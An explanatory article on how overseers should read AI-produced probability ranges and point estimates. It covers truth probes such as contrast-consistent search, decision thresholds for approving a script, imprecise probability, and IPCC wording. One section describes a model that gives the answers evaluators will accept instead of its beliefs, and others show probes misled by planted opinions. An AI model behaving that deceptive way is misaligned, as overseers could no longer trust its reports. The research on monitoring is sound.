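# How human overseers interpret probability ranges and point estimates from AI systems

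## What a probability range is and how an AI system comes to report one

An AI system that judges whether a statement is true, or whether an action is safe, can express its judgement as one probability or as a range of probabilities. An overseer is someone who uses this output to approve, reject or investigate something. Suppose an overseer must decide whether a software agent may run a script on a company server, and a monitoring system has scored the statement "this script is safe to run". The overseer's screen might show "70% likely to be true" or "35% to 95%", and both can come from the same internal scores. Researchers have studied how people interpret such estimates in climate reports, intelligence forecasts and weather forecasts, but apparently nobody has yet tested overseers on ranges that come from competing signals inside an AI model.

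### Probabilities, ranges and intervals

A point estimate is a single probability for a yes-or-no question, such as a 70% chance that a script is safe. A probability range gives a lower and an upper probability for one such question, such as 35% to 95%. It looks much like an outcome interval, which gives a lower and an upper value for a quantity, as in a forecast that a region will warm by 2 to 5 degrees. Warming could be measured at any value in that interval, but nobody will ever observe a probability of 35% or 95%, because the script is either safe or not. The probability range describes how loosely the evidence determines the probability that it is safe.

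Uncertainty about the script is epistemic, meaning it comes from missing knowledge. A competent programmer could resolve it by reading every line, unlike uncertainty about the next roll of a fair die, which no amount of reading can resolve. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probability itself. If a bag holds 50 red and 50 black balls, the chance of drawing red is 50%. If it holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black, the chance could be anything from 0% to 100%. A sensible person might give a point estimate of 50% for both bags, but a range would show the difference between them.

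Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A system is calibrated at 70% if about 70 of every 100 statements that it scores at 70% turn out to be true. Ranges are much harder to check this way. If 100 statements are labeled "35% to 95%", the label is consistent with 40 of them being true and also with 90, and a label of "0% to 100%" is consistent with any result.

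A probability range also differs from a confidence interval. A pollster who interviews 1,000 people and finds 52% support for a candidate can report a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 55%. That 95% is a coverage level, meaning that if the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true share. The range "35% to 95%" has no coverage level (the 95% is its upper end). It also doesn't specify how likely each value inside it is, though a reader may assume that values near the middle, 65%, are the most likely. More interviews tend to narrow the pollster's interval, while an extra score can only widen or leave unchanged a range that runs from the lowest score to the highest.

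The two numbers are easiest to understand as a pair of bets. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) uses statistician Peter Walley's interpretation, in which the lower probability of an event is the highest price a person would pay for a bet on it. With a range of 35% to 95%, that person would pay up to 35 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the script is safe. The upper probability is one minus the lower probability of the opposite event, so the same person would pay up to 5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the script is unsafe. The person declines both bets at higher prices, but an overseer who must either run the script or block it cannot decline to choose.

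### Looking for truth inside the model

The obvious way to get a probability from an AI system is to ask for one, but people train these systems partly by rewarding answers that human raters judge to be correct, and those answers are not always true. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training strategy that looks only at behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. A system that gives the answers it predicts the evaluator will accept behaves the same in training as one that reports its beliefs, and their answers differ only later, on questions that the evaluator cannot check. This is why researchers are interested in reading a model's judgement from its internal activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output.

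Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a way to do this without telling the method which statements are true. They called it contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It starts from questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model processes both versions, and the researchers record its activations. From each "Yes" version they subtract the average of all "Yes" versions, and they treat the "No" versions likewise, so that the mere presence of the word stops mattering. They then fit a probe, a weighted sum of the activations that a further step squeezes into a number between 0 and 1. Write $p^+$ for the probe's score on the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for its score on the "No" version. The fitting procedure looks for weights that make this quantity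 small on average:

$$[p^+ - (1 - p^-)]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The left-hand term penalises probabilities for a statement and its negation that don't add up to one. A probe could reduce that term to zero by scoring everything at 0.5, so the right-hand term penalises noncommittal scores. If the "Yes" version scores 0.8 and the "No" version 0.3, the terms are 0.01 and 0.09. The method then reports the average of 0.8 and 1 − 0.3, which is 75%.

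Across ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. In one model, the activations still contained information about the right answer when misleading prompts made the outputs less accurate. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of that model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

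Two limits of CCS matter for probability ranges. CCS finds a signal that flips between a statement and its negation, but it doesn't identify which end of the signal means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. They also left the calibration of the probabilities to future work. A CCS score of 75% is a position on a scale, and nobody has shown that 75 of every 100 statements with that score are true.

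### A few truth-like features, or many

Properties other than truth also flip under negation. If most people believe a statement, most people disbelieve its negation, so a signal for popular opinion would also pass the CCS test. Such a signal is a candidate truth feature, meaning that it behaves consistently enough to be the model's representation of truth but may track something else.

Collin Burns's plan for finding what a language model believes rests on four hypotheses. The first is that a model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features, because few of them help it predict text. It helps to represent whether a statement is true and whether a typical person would think it true, but not what one particular celebrity thinks about every topic. The second is that researchers can list these features by finding one, then repeatedly searching for another that passes the same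 test and is uncorrelated with those already found. The third is that one feature on the list will be what the model itself believes, and the fourth is that researchers can identify it without human labels. Burns thought that making the list might be most of the work, because he expected one to three yes-or-no facts to be enough to identify the right feature, and three such facts can distinguish eight candidates. For instance, on questions too hard for any human, the "what people would say" feature should stay near 50% while the model's own belief remains confident.

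The evidence since then is mixed. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of a question, even an arbitrary one, can score perfectly on the CCS test. If the probe outputs the property for the "Yes" version and its opposite for the "No" version, both penalty terms are zero. The proof doesn't show that the fitting procedure will find such a property, so they also ran experiments. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to chance, and many CCS runs separated the two words perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt contained a randomly assigned verdict from an expert called Alice, and the probes predicted her verdict rather than the review's sentiment.

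Listing more than one feature can help with this. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) recast CCS so that it returns a ranked set of directions. On COPA, a dataset of everyday causes and effects where CCS does little better than guessing, the top direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, while the second gave the correct answer 70% of the time. This result fits Burns's idea of a list, but it is also a reason not to trust a direction just because it ranks first.

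Researchers disagree about how long the list gets. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) ran CCS repeatedly, forcing each new probe to lie at right angles to all the earlier ones. He got 20 probes with only slightly declining accuracy, and concluded that identifying the model's belief in the list would take at least 20 bits of information, not three. One of the method's developers replied that the 20 probes may sort statements into the same two groups, which would make them functionally a single feature. Roger also found that the probes were badly overconfident on new questions. Their penalty score was sometimes worse than the 0.20 a probe would get by answering "40%" to everything.

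Later work makes a single truth signal look less likely. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the truth direction depends on the layer of the network, emerges earlier for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and shifts with the instructions in the prompt. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared directions for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models and found that they are not exact opposites, although CCS treats them as two ends of one scale. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), however, reports that a probe for what people of a past era believed was almost at right angles to the probe for truth, roughly as Burns's picture of separate features predicts. The same paper cautions that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a sentence is rather than whether it is true.

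### Three ways to report candidates that disagree

A developer may well end up with several candidates and no reliable way to choose among them. Suppose three remain, and they score "this script is safe to run" at 95%, 80% and 35%. The average report gives their mean, 70%. The worst-case report gives the most cautious score, 35%. The interval report gives the lowest and highest scores, "35% to 95%". The choice of report matters most when an approval threshold lies between 35% and 70%, because the average then clears it and the worst case does not.

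*probly* (2026) describes a machine learning method that closely resembles the interval report, called a "credal wrapper". It trains several copies of a network from different random starting points (ten in the paper's experiments) and takes the minimum and maximum of their probabilities for each possible answer. These bounds define a credal set, which contains every probability assignment within them. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) notes that if the set consists of all weighted blends of the members' predictions, its extremes are always predictions of individual members. Any blend of 95%, 80% and 35%, including the average report, therefore falls within the interval from 35% to 95%, and the interval does not show which blend a developer would have chosen.

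Averaging and keeping the interval also treat disagreement differently. *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026) contrasts a method that averages the members' predictions and measures uncertainty from the average with one that keeps the lower and upper probabilities. It points out that the interval's width depends only on how far apart the members are. This is reasonable to measure for copies of one network, because they all learned the same task from correct answers, so where they differ, the training data probably didn't settle the answer. Candidate truth features have no such common target. The one at 95% may track what most programmers would say about the script, and the one at 35% what the model has worked out about it, so they may disagree because they answer different questions.

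### When the candidates agree on something false

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how well label-free methods work when a model's activations contain something more prominent than truth. They compared CCS with prompting methods, other probes, and probes trained on labels from an easier task. They used two versions of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026.

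One test paired each problem in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution. When the researchers added a sentence in which a professor endorses a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they instead marked a random solution with extra punctuation, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy. Changing the tense lowered accuracy by no more than 2 points for most methods. Features that the model represents more strongly seem to reduce accuracy more, and other people's opinions are among the most strongly represented.

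The same thing happened with features that nobody had planted. LIAR is a dataset of political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about which statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the leaning better than the facts. Civil Comments is a set of comments from news sites. When the prompt was about whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' answers depended at least as much on whether it was toxic.

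A test with computer commands most closely resembles the case of the overseer with the script. The methods had to rank safe command sequences above malicious ones after training on sets in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, as most real examples would be. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. Only one method scored above 0.75, a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers. It scored 0.87 on the larger model and 0.67 on the smaller.

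Canavan and colleagues also tried ensembles, which combine 128 or 256 probes into one weighted score. In a plain-language summary, they say they hoped that one of the predictors might correspond to the truth. Some ensembles weighted probes by their agreement with the rest, and others by their performance on the easy labelled task. Ensembles built from the directions along which the activations vary most avoided the political-leaning trap on LIAR but fell into the equivalent trap on Civil Comments. An ensemble only helps if enough of its probes track truth, and there is no way to check this without labels.

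The last test mixed mathematics with political claims that have no factual answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the mathematics scores near the ends of its scale and the political claims scores near the middle. The researchers calculated what share of the spread in scores came from the mathematics. This share approaches 100% if the political scores cluster in the middle, and it is 50% if a method scores both kinds of claim in the same way. It was below 60% for every label-free and easy-to-hard method, including some that ranked the mathematical solutions well. One prompting method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

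None of these experiments produced a range, because the ensembles always reduced their results to a single score, but a range could mislead in the same way. Suppose the professor in the prompt endorses a wrong answer, and a developer has three candidates that all follow the professor, scoring the answer at 91%, 94% and 96%. The reported range would be "91% to 96%", which is narrow even though the answer is wrong. For a political claim, the same three candidates could produce an equally narrow range even though no correct answer exists.

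A reported range is guaranteed to contain the model's own belief if that belief is among the candidates. Whether it is among them depends on Burns's third hypothesis and on the search that is supposed to find it, and the belief may itself be false. A longer list of candidates does not make a narrow range more trustworthy. If Roger's 20 probes really are one feature, as his critic suggested, then a range across all 20 counts the same candidate 20 times. A wide range can also mislead, because a single candidate that tracks punctuation, or the words "Banana" and "Shed", can pull the lower end down to 35% on a question that the model could answer.

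## One approval decision with three disagreeing truth scores

How sure an overseer should be before running the script depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose that repairing the damage from an unsafe script would take 10 hours, blocking a safe one would waste 2 hours, and a correct decision would lose no time. Assume for now that one of the three candidates, with their scores of 95%, 80% and 35%, is right and calibrated, and that each is equally likely to be that one. The probability that this script is safe is then the average of the scores, 70%. The equal chances are a convenient assumption, and much of the philosophical dispute about ranges is over whether anyone has good grounds for making it.

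### The approval threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the script is safe, $C_a$ the cost of approving an unsafe script and $C_r$ the cost of rejecting a safe one. The expected loss of a decision is what it would cost on average over many scripts with the same probability:

$$L(\text{approve}) = C_a(1-p), \qquad L(\text{reject}) = C_r\,p$$

Approving has the lower expected loss when $C_a(1-p)$ is less than $C_r\,p$, which is the case when

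$$p > \frac{C_a}{C_a + C_r}$$

If approving an unsafe script loses 10 hours and rejecting a safe one loses 2, the overseer should approve only when the probability that the script is safe is above 10/12, or about 83%. At 70%, approving loses 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 hours on average and rejecting loses 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 hours, so the overseer should reject the script even though it is probably safe.

Now suppose a colleague wants to run the same script on a test server. Damage there would take only 4 hours to repair, and blocking a safe script would also delay the colleague's team by 4 hours. With equal losses, the threshold is 50%, so the overseer should approve at 70%. The table gives the expected loss in hours for each decision, at each candidate's score and at the average.

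| Probability that the script is safe | Main server: approve | Main server: reject | Test server: approve | Test server: reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 35% | 6.5 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 70% (average) | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

### Settling on one end of the range

An overseer who sees "35% to 95%" and takes 95% as the answer will expect approval on the main server to lose 0.5 hours and rejection to lose 1.9. That overseer will approve and lose 3.0 hours on average, 1.6 more than the 1.4 hours lost by rejecting.

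On the test server, taking the lower end loses just as much time, even though it looks more careful. At 35%, rejecting appears to lose an average of 1.4 hours and approving 2.6, so the overseer rejects. The true averages are 2.8 for rejecting and 1.2 for approving, so the mistake again adds 1.6 hours to the average loss. Any overseer who believed the worst-case report, which shows only 35%, would make this mistake.

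The extra loss from a wrong decision is the sum of the two costs multiplied by the distance between the true probability and the threshold. That is 12 × (0.833 − 0.70) on the main server and 8 × (0.70 − 0.50) on the test server. An overseer who settles on one end of the range still decides correctly if that end and the average fall on the same side of the threshold. The lower end therefore gives the right decision on the main server, and the upper end gives the right decision on the test server. The midpoint, 65%, gives the right decision on both. It differs from the average, 70%, because it ignores the middle candidate, so it would give the wrong decision only for a threshold between the two. Whether people actually settle on one end is an empirical question.

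### Rules that use both ends

An overseer can also use the whole range without picking a number from it. One way is to find each decision's largest expected loss across the range and choose the decision whose largest loss is smaller. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the general form of this worst-case rule, for rewards rather than losses. On the main server, the largest expected loss is 6.5 hours for approving, if the right figure is 35%, and 1.9 hours for rejecting, if the right figure is 95%, so the overseer rejects. On the test server, the largest expected losses are 2.6 hours for approving and 3.8 hours for rejecting, so the overseer approves.

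Both decisions match what an overseer would decide from the 70% average, but the second differs from what they would decide if they took the lower end as the answer. Blocking a safe script also does harm, and the expected harm from blocking is greatest at the upper end of the range. A worst-case report therefore omits the upper end, which the worst-case rule needs.

Kosoy also points out an odd consequence of the rule, which is that a random choice can have a better worst case than any definite one. If the overseer approved scripts like this one on the main server with a probability of one in six, the expected loss would be 1.67 hours whatever the chance that they were safe. Always rejecting them could bring an expected loss of 1.9 hours. But few organisations would let an overseer decide at random which risky scripts to run, and if the chance of safety is 70%, rejection has the lower expected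 loss, at 1.4 hours.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the worst case and the best. The overseer chooses a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for pessimism and scores each decision by

$$\alpha \times (\text{worst expected loss}) + (1-\alpha) \times (\text{best expected loss})$$

On the main server this gives $0.5 + 6\alpha$ for approving and $0.7 + 1.2\alpha$ for rejecting. Approving scores better only if $\alpha$ is below 1/24, so an overseer would have to be almost completely optimistic to run the script. On the test server the scores are $0.2 + 2.4\alpha$ and $1.4 + 2.4\alpha$, so approving scores better at every value of $\alpha$, however pessimistic the overseer is in Hurwicz's sense.

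The range doesn't determine which rule to use, or which $\alpha$. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) shows that this is also a problem for whoever produces the range. A scoring rule is a formula that rewards forecasters based on what they forecast and what then happens. For single probabilities, some scoring rules always give an honest forecast the highest expected reward. The paper proves that no such rule exists for ranges if the forecaster doesn't know how the decision maker will use them. It gets around this by having the decision maker announce the odds of using various weighted averages and pick one only after the forecast is in. A developer who wanted to train an AI system to report honest ranges would probably have to decide first how overseers would use them.

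### What it is worth to learn which candidate is right

If the overseer accepts the equal weights and has to decide immediately, the range adds nothing to the 70%. It can help if the overseer has time to find out which candidate is right before deciding about the main server. If all three had scored the script at 70%, finding out would not help, because the overseer would still reject the script and lose 1.4 hours on average.

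With the split scores, the overseer would approve if the 95% candidate turned out to be right, losing 0.5 hours on average. If either of the others was right, the overseer would reject, losing 1.6 hours at 80% or 0.7 at 35%. The expected loss before finding out is

$$\frac{0.5 + 1.6 + 0.7}{3} \approx 0.93$$

This is about 0.47 hours less than 1.4, so finding out which candidate is right would be worth up to 28 minutes. The whole saving comes from the one case in three where the overseer switches to approving. On the test server, the expected loss falls from 1.2 hours to 0.8, and the saving comes from the 35% candidate.

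Even when the range is wide, learning which score is right may not be worthwhile. Scores of 80%, 70% and 60% also average 70%, but all three are below 83%, so the overseer would reject the script whichever was right. The value of learning which score is right also depends on the scores between the ends of the range. If the middle score were 90% instead of 80%, the screen would still show "35% to 95%", but learning which was right would be worth 0.73 hours.

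The value of investigating also depends on what the overseer investigates. If a programmer could read the script and establish for certain whether it was safe, the expected loss would fall from 1.4 hours to zero. The reduction would be the same if all three candidates agreed on 70%, so their disagreement raises the value of checking the candidates but not of reading the script.

A single average can also mislead an overseer when several decisions depend on the same candidates. Suppose ten different scripts each have the scores 95%, 80% and 35%, and the overseer wants to know the chance that all ten are safe. Multiplying the ten averages of 70% together gives about 3%. But suppose the same candidate is right about every script, and the scripts are otherwise unrelated. Then the chance is 60% if the 95% candidate is right, 11% if the 80% candidate is right and almost zero if the 35% candidate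 is right, for an average of 24%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the general reason: even if everyone in a group considers two events independent, the events may not be independent under the average of their probabilities.

### One number and how far it might move

None of these benefits strictly requires a range. Gregory Lewis, in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that a forecaster whose best guess is 12% should report 12%, because "roughly 10%" or "pretty unlikely" loses information. The forecaster should separately state the estimate's resilience, meaning how far it would probably move with more work. In one of his examples, a forecaster gives a 12% chance of famine and expects that estimate to shift by 6 percentage points after another five hours of thought. Lewis thinks someone who has to act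 before doing that work should use the unrounded number.

For the script, such a report might be "70%, and likely to move by about 23 percentage points once someone finds out which candidate is right". (The three candidates are 25, 10 and 35 points from the average, so their mean distance is about 23.) This gives the overseer one number to compare with the threshold, with no range endpoints to settle on. It also suggests that checking could be worthwhile, since an upward move of just over 13 points would change the decision on the main server.

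The clue is rough because it leaves out the direction. An overseer who assumed the estimate was equally likely to rise or fall by 23 points would value the check at 0.6 hours instead of 0.47. A developer could fix this by showing all three scores next to the average. Lewis would presumably not object, since he argues against replacing the best guess, and one of his examples puts a range after it. On these numbers, "70%, with candidates at 35%, 80% and 95%" is a better report than the range alone, provided the 70% is meaningful.

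### Whether equal weights have any basis

Philosophers who defend imprecise probabilities hold that when evidence is thin or ambiguous, a reasonable person's degree of belief may be a range, or a set of probabilities, with no single best guess inside it. The philosopher James Joyce has argued that when evidence is ambiguous in a symmetrical way, the right response is to avoid precise probabilities rather than assign them symmetrically. His argument is an objection to the 70%, because the overseer's lack of any reason to trust one candidate more than another isn't evidence that each has a one-in-three chance of being right.

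The objection has some force here, because the average depends on how the developer counts the candidates. If the search for truth-like features had returned five slightly different versions of the 95% candidate along with the other two, the equally weighted average of the seven scores would be 84%. That is just over the threshold for the main server, so the overseer would approve, even though the range would still be 35% to 95%. This could easily happen, given the suspicion that Roger's 20 probes were really one feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with methods that spread probability evenly over the possibilities, since their results can depend on seemingly arbitrary choices about how to describe the situation.

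The weights can be far from equal without changing the decision for either server. If the 95% and 80% candidates have equal weight, rejecting is better on the main server when the 35% candidate has a weight of more than about 8%, and approving is better on the test server unless it has more than about 71%. An overseer with only a vague idea of how far to trust each candidate could therefore still make both decisions with some confidence. The exact weights would matter if the costs were 7 and 3, because the threshold would then be 70%, the same as the equal-weight average, and a small change in the weights could change the decision.

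Defenders of imprecise probabilities also deny that a range is just an estimate with low resilience. In *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that a person with an imprecise belief isn't predicting which precise belief they would reach after more thought, since they may never have a good enough reason to weigh the considerations in one exact way. His post is about what people should believe, and he explicitly sets aside how they should communicate it, so an overseer could agree with him and still find Lewis's format more useful on a screen.

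DiGiovanni starts from a rule called maximality, which ranks one action above another only if it has the better expected result at every probability in the set. If the whole range is on one side of the threshold, the decision is clear without weighting the candidates. For the script, the thresholds for both servers are inside the range, so approving and rejecting are both acceptable on either server. With a range of 35% to 95%, both are acceptable whenever a wrong approval is between about half as bad and 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection, so an overseer using this rule would rarely get an answer. DiGiovanni accepts that maximality often leaves several options open, and suggests choosing among them on other grounds, such as moral constraints. For an overseer, the equivalent might be a company policy against running unreviewed code on the main server.

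Critics reply that the ends of a range are as arbitrary as any single number. DiGiovanni concedes that setting exact boundaries involves arbitrary choices, but he thinks it involves fewer than a precise probability does. Jesse Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, points out that nearly everyone would find it silly for a friend to put the chance of rain at 0.50496847. In his view, they already accept that beliefs can be imprecise, and the remaining question is how imprecise a belief should be in a particular case.

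When the ends of the range come from candidate truth features, the developer doesn't have to invent them, but they depend on which candidates the search finds. Suppose it returned a fourth candidate that tracked something irrelevant, such as punctuation, and scored the script at 2%. The average would fall to 53%, and an overseer using it would still approve the script on the test server. An overseer using the worst-case rule would reject it, because approving could now lose 3.92 hours and rejecting could still lose only 3.8. A single bad candidate can therefore distort the range more than the average, although duplicates distort only the average. Neither report is safe if the developer suspects both problems, which is another reason to show every score.

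### Decisions that make sense only separately

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person would never have a probability range as a degree of belief, because there is no good account of how to act on one. His main example is two bets on the same statement, offered one immediately after the other. The first loses 10 dollars if the statement is true and wins 15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both gains 5 dollars for certain. The first bet is favourable if the statement's probability is below 60%, and the second if it is above 40%. For someone whose range is 35% to 95%, maximality makes each bet optional, so they may refuse both and give up a certain 5 dollars.

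The same thing can happen with the two servers. Since either decision is acceptable on each server, an overseer may approve the script on the main server and reject it on the test server. The overseer then loses 4 hours if the script is safe and 10 if it is unsafe. Rejecting it on the main server and approving it on the test server would lose 2 hours if it is safe and 4 if it is unsafe. The overseer's combination is worse in both cases, so no probability could justify it. Someone who used the upper end of the range for one decision and the lower end for the other would end up with the same combination.

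Elga considered a rule of betting as if the probability were the midpoint of the range. This rules out refusing both bets, but he thought it defeated the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 65%, it is strange that it should support betting as if the probability were 65%.

The worst-case rule does better. Elga thought that it also allowed a person to refuse both bets, but withdrew this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012). Someone who follows the rule and thinks ahead will see that if they accept the first bet, they will also accept the second, since the two together guarantee 5 dollars. If they refuse the first, they will also refuse the second and gain nothing, so they accept both. The worst-case rule likewise leads to the better combination on the two servers.

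However, Elga also noted that people who follow the worst-case rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. A puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can show how. Someone picks a statement that a player knows nothing about. They write whichever is true, the statement or its negation, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. They then disguise the coin so that nobody can tell which side is heads, and toss it. Before looking, the player thinks heads has a probability of 50%. Suppose the statement lands face up. The coin has then landed heads only if the statement is true. The player has no idea whether it is, so the probability of heads could now be anything from 0% to 100%. The same happens if the negation lands face up.

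The player can now buy a ticket for 4 dollars that pays 10 dollars if the coin landed heads. Before the player looks at the coin, the ticket has an expected profit of 1 dollar. After the player looks, its worst-case value is zero, so the player would refuse it. A player who follows the worst-case rule would therefore pay up to a dollar not to look. This makes the rule awkward for overseers, whose job is partly to look for more information.

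Bradley and Steele (2014) reject Elga's standard in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, arguing that his assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. In an online discussion of Elga's paper, *subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2026), one commenter replied that a person who knows about both bets in advance should choose among the four combinations of accepting and refusing them, and that refusing both is obviously the wrong choice. Elga had already answered proposals of this kind. He argued that by the time the second bet is offered, the first is over and doesn't affect the possible winnings from the second, so the earlier refusal shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about money.

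An overseer could follow the commenter's advice if both requests appeared on the same screen, but they may arrive days apart and go to different people. Two overseers who each see "35% to 95%" could together produce the bad combination, even if both follow maximality correctly. If both saw "70%" and knew the stakes, one would reject the script on the main server and the other would approve it on the test server.

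## Climate reports that use words for probability ranges

The calculations for the two servers assume that an overseer understands the numbers in a report as its producer meant them. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate research for governments. The IPCC states many probability ranges as words. For example, "likely" means a probability of 66% to 100%. Readers tend to take these words as less extreme than the IPCC intended, and printing the numbers beside the words only partly corrects this.

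### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors use one scale for how probable an outcome is and another for how well supported a finding is. The IPCC defined the seven main terms of the likelihood scale in the summary of its Sixth Assessment's physical science report. The right-hand column of this table shows what the ranges would be if each term stopped where the next one began.

| Term | Official range | Range without overlaps |
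|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 90–99% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 1–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The Fifth Assessment used the same scale, and the IPCC has not yet published a Seventh. The IPCC (2026) scheduled the first expert review of the new physical science report for August to October 2026. In December, governments agreed to fund another year of work but put off deciding when the reports should come out, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

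The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high". Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, explain that IPCC authors judge how robust the evidence is and how much scientists agree, and that confidence should rise with both. Under the guidance, authors should give a likelihood for an event only when their confidence is high or very high. An author could therefore say that drawing a red ball is "about as likely as not" for the bag with 50 red and 50 black balls. For the bag with an unknown mix, the guidance would favour describing the evidence without giving a likelihood.

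In practice, authors combine likelihood terms with "medium confidence", which changes how even experts read them. Kause and colleagues asked scientists contributing to the Sixth Assessment what probability range best fitted various combinations of likelihood and confidence terms. For "likely" with high confidence, 50% of the scientists' ranges lay within the official one. That share fell to 18% with medium confidence, as the ranges grew wider and moved toward a probability of 50%. For "very unlikely", the share fell from 42% to 20%.

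Some of these departures may be reasonable. A scientist who has only medium confidence that a probability is between 66% and 100% presumably thinks it could be lower. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, defend a more systematic way to relate the two scales. Under this proposal, the same evidence can support a wide range with high confidence or a narrow range with lower confidence, because the wide range is more likely to contain the right value. An overseer could likewise be very confident that the script's chance of being safe is between 35% and 95%, and much less confident that it is between 65% and 75%.

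### Where "likely" ends

Under the official definitions, a probability of 95% is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely" at once. But someone who thinks an outcome has a 95% chance would normally call it "very likely", so a reader who sees only "likely" could reasonably conclude that the chance is below 90%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, note that the official meaning is unintuitive. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, recommended that the IPCC use categories that don't overlap.

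The two readings could lead to different decisions about the script. The main server's threshold was about 83%. If "likely to be safe" means 66% to 100%, the midpoint is also 83%, and an overseer who went by the midpoint would be close to undecided. If it means 66% to 90%, the midpoint is 78%, and the same overseer would reject the script.

### A word, a table, or numbers in the sentence

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 people from a university community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the probability that the report's authors intended, and the lowest and highest values they could have meant. One group had no guidance, and another could open the IPCC's table of probability words whenever they liked. The other two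 groups saw a numerical range next to the probability word in every sentence, with one group seeing the official range and the other a narrower one.

Very few people who read sentences without numbers gave ranges that matched the official ones. For "very likely", 3% of the group without guidance gave lowest and highest values both above 90%, and the table raised this only to 6%. The median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Including numbers in the sentence lowered these medians to 24% and 17%, and raised the medians for "likely" from 67% to 70% and for "very likely" from 86% to 90%.

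Double negatives in a few of the sentences may have confused some readers into giving high numbers, but they are probably not the main explanation, because estimates for the same term did not differ systematically from sentence to sentence. The researchers had introduced the double negatives by rewriting those sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" so that each main term was used equally often. One result was a statement that it was unlikely that there had not been significant warming.

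Participants also took narrower ranges to mean more precise estimates, which is encouraging for interval reports. When "very likely" came with a 5-point range, their own lowest and highest values were typically 11 points apart, compared with 23 points for the official 10-point range. For "likely", the spread was 19 points with a 10-point range and 32 points with the official 34-point range. With the narrower range for each term, though, participants' spread was still about twice as wide as the range they were shown.

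Budescu's group repeated the comparison in a US survey, published in *Climatic Change* in 2012. Wintle and colleagues report that the average estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were only 10 points apart, at 54% and 44%. Respondents with access to the table did no better than those without it.

A much larger study followed in 2014, with 25 samples from 24 countries, 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses. It compared sentences with a link to the table to sentences that contained the numbers, such as "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to Budescu, people in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the authors intended. When the numbers were in the sentence, people distinguished the terms better and interpreted them more similarly across languages. Most people opened the table only about one time in eight.

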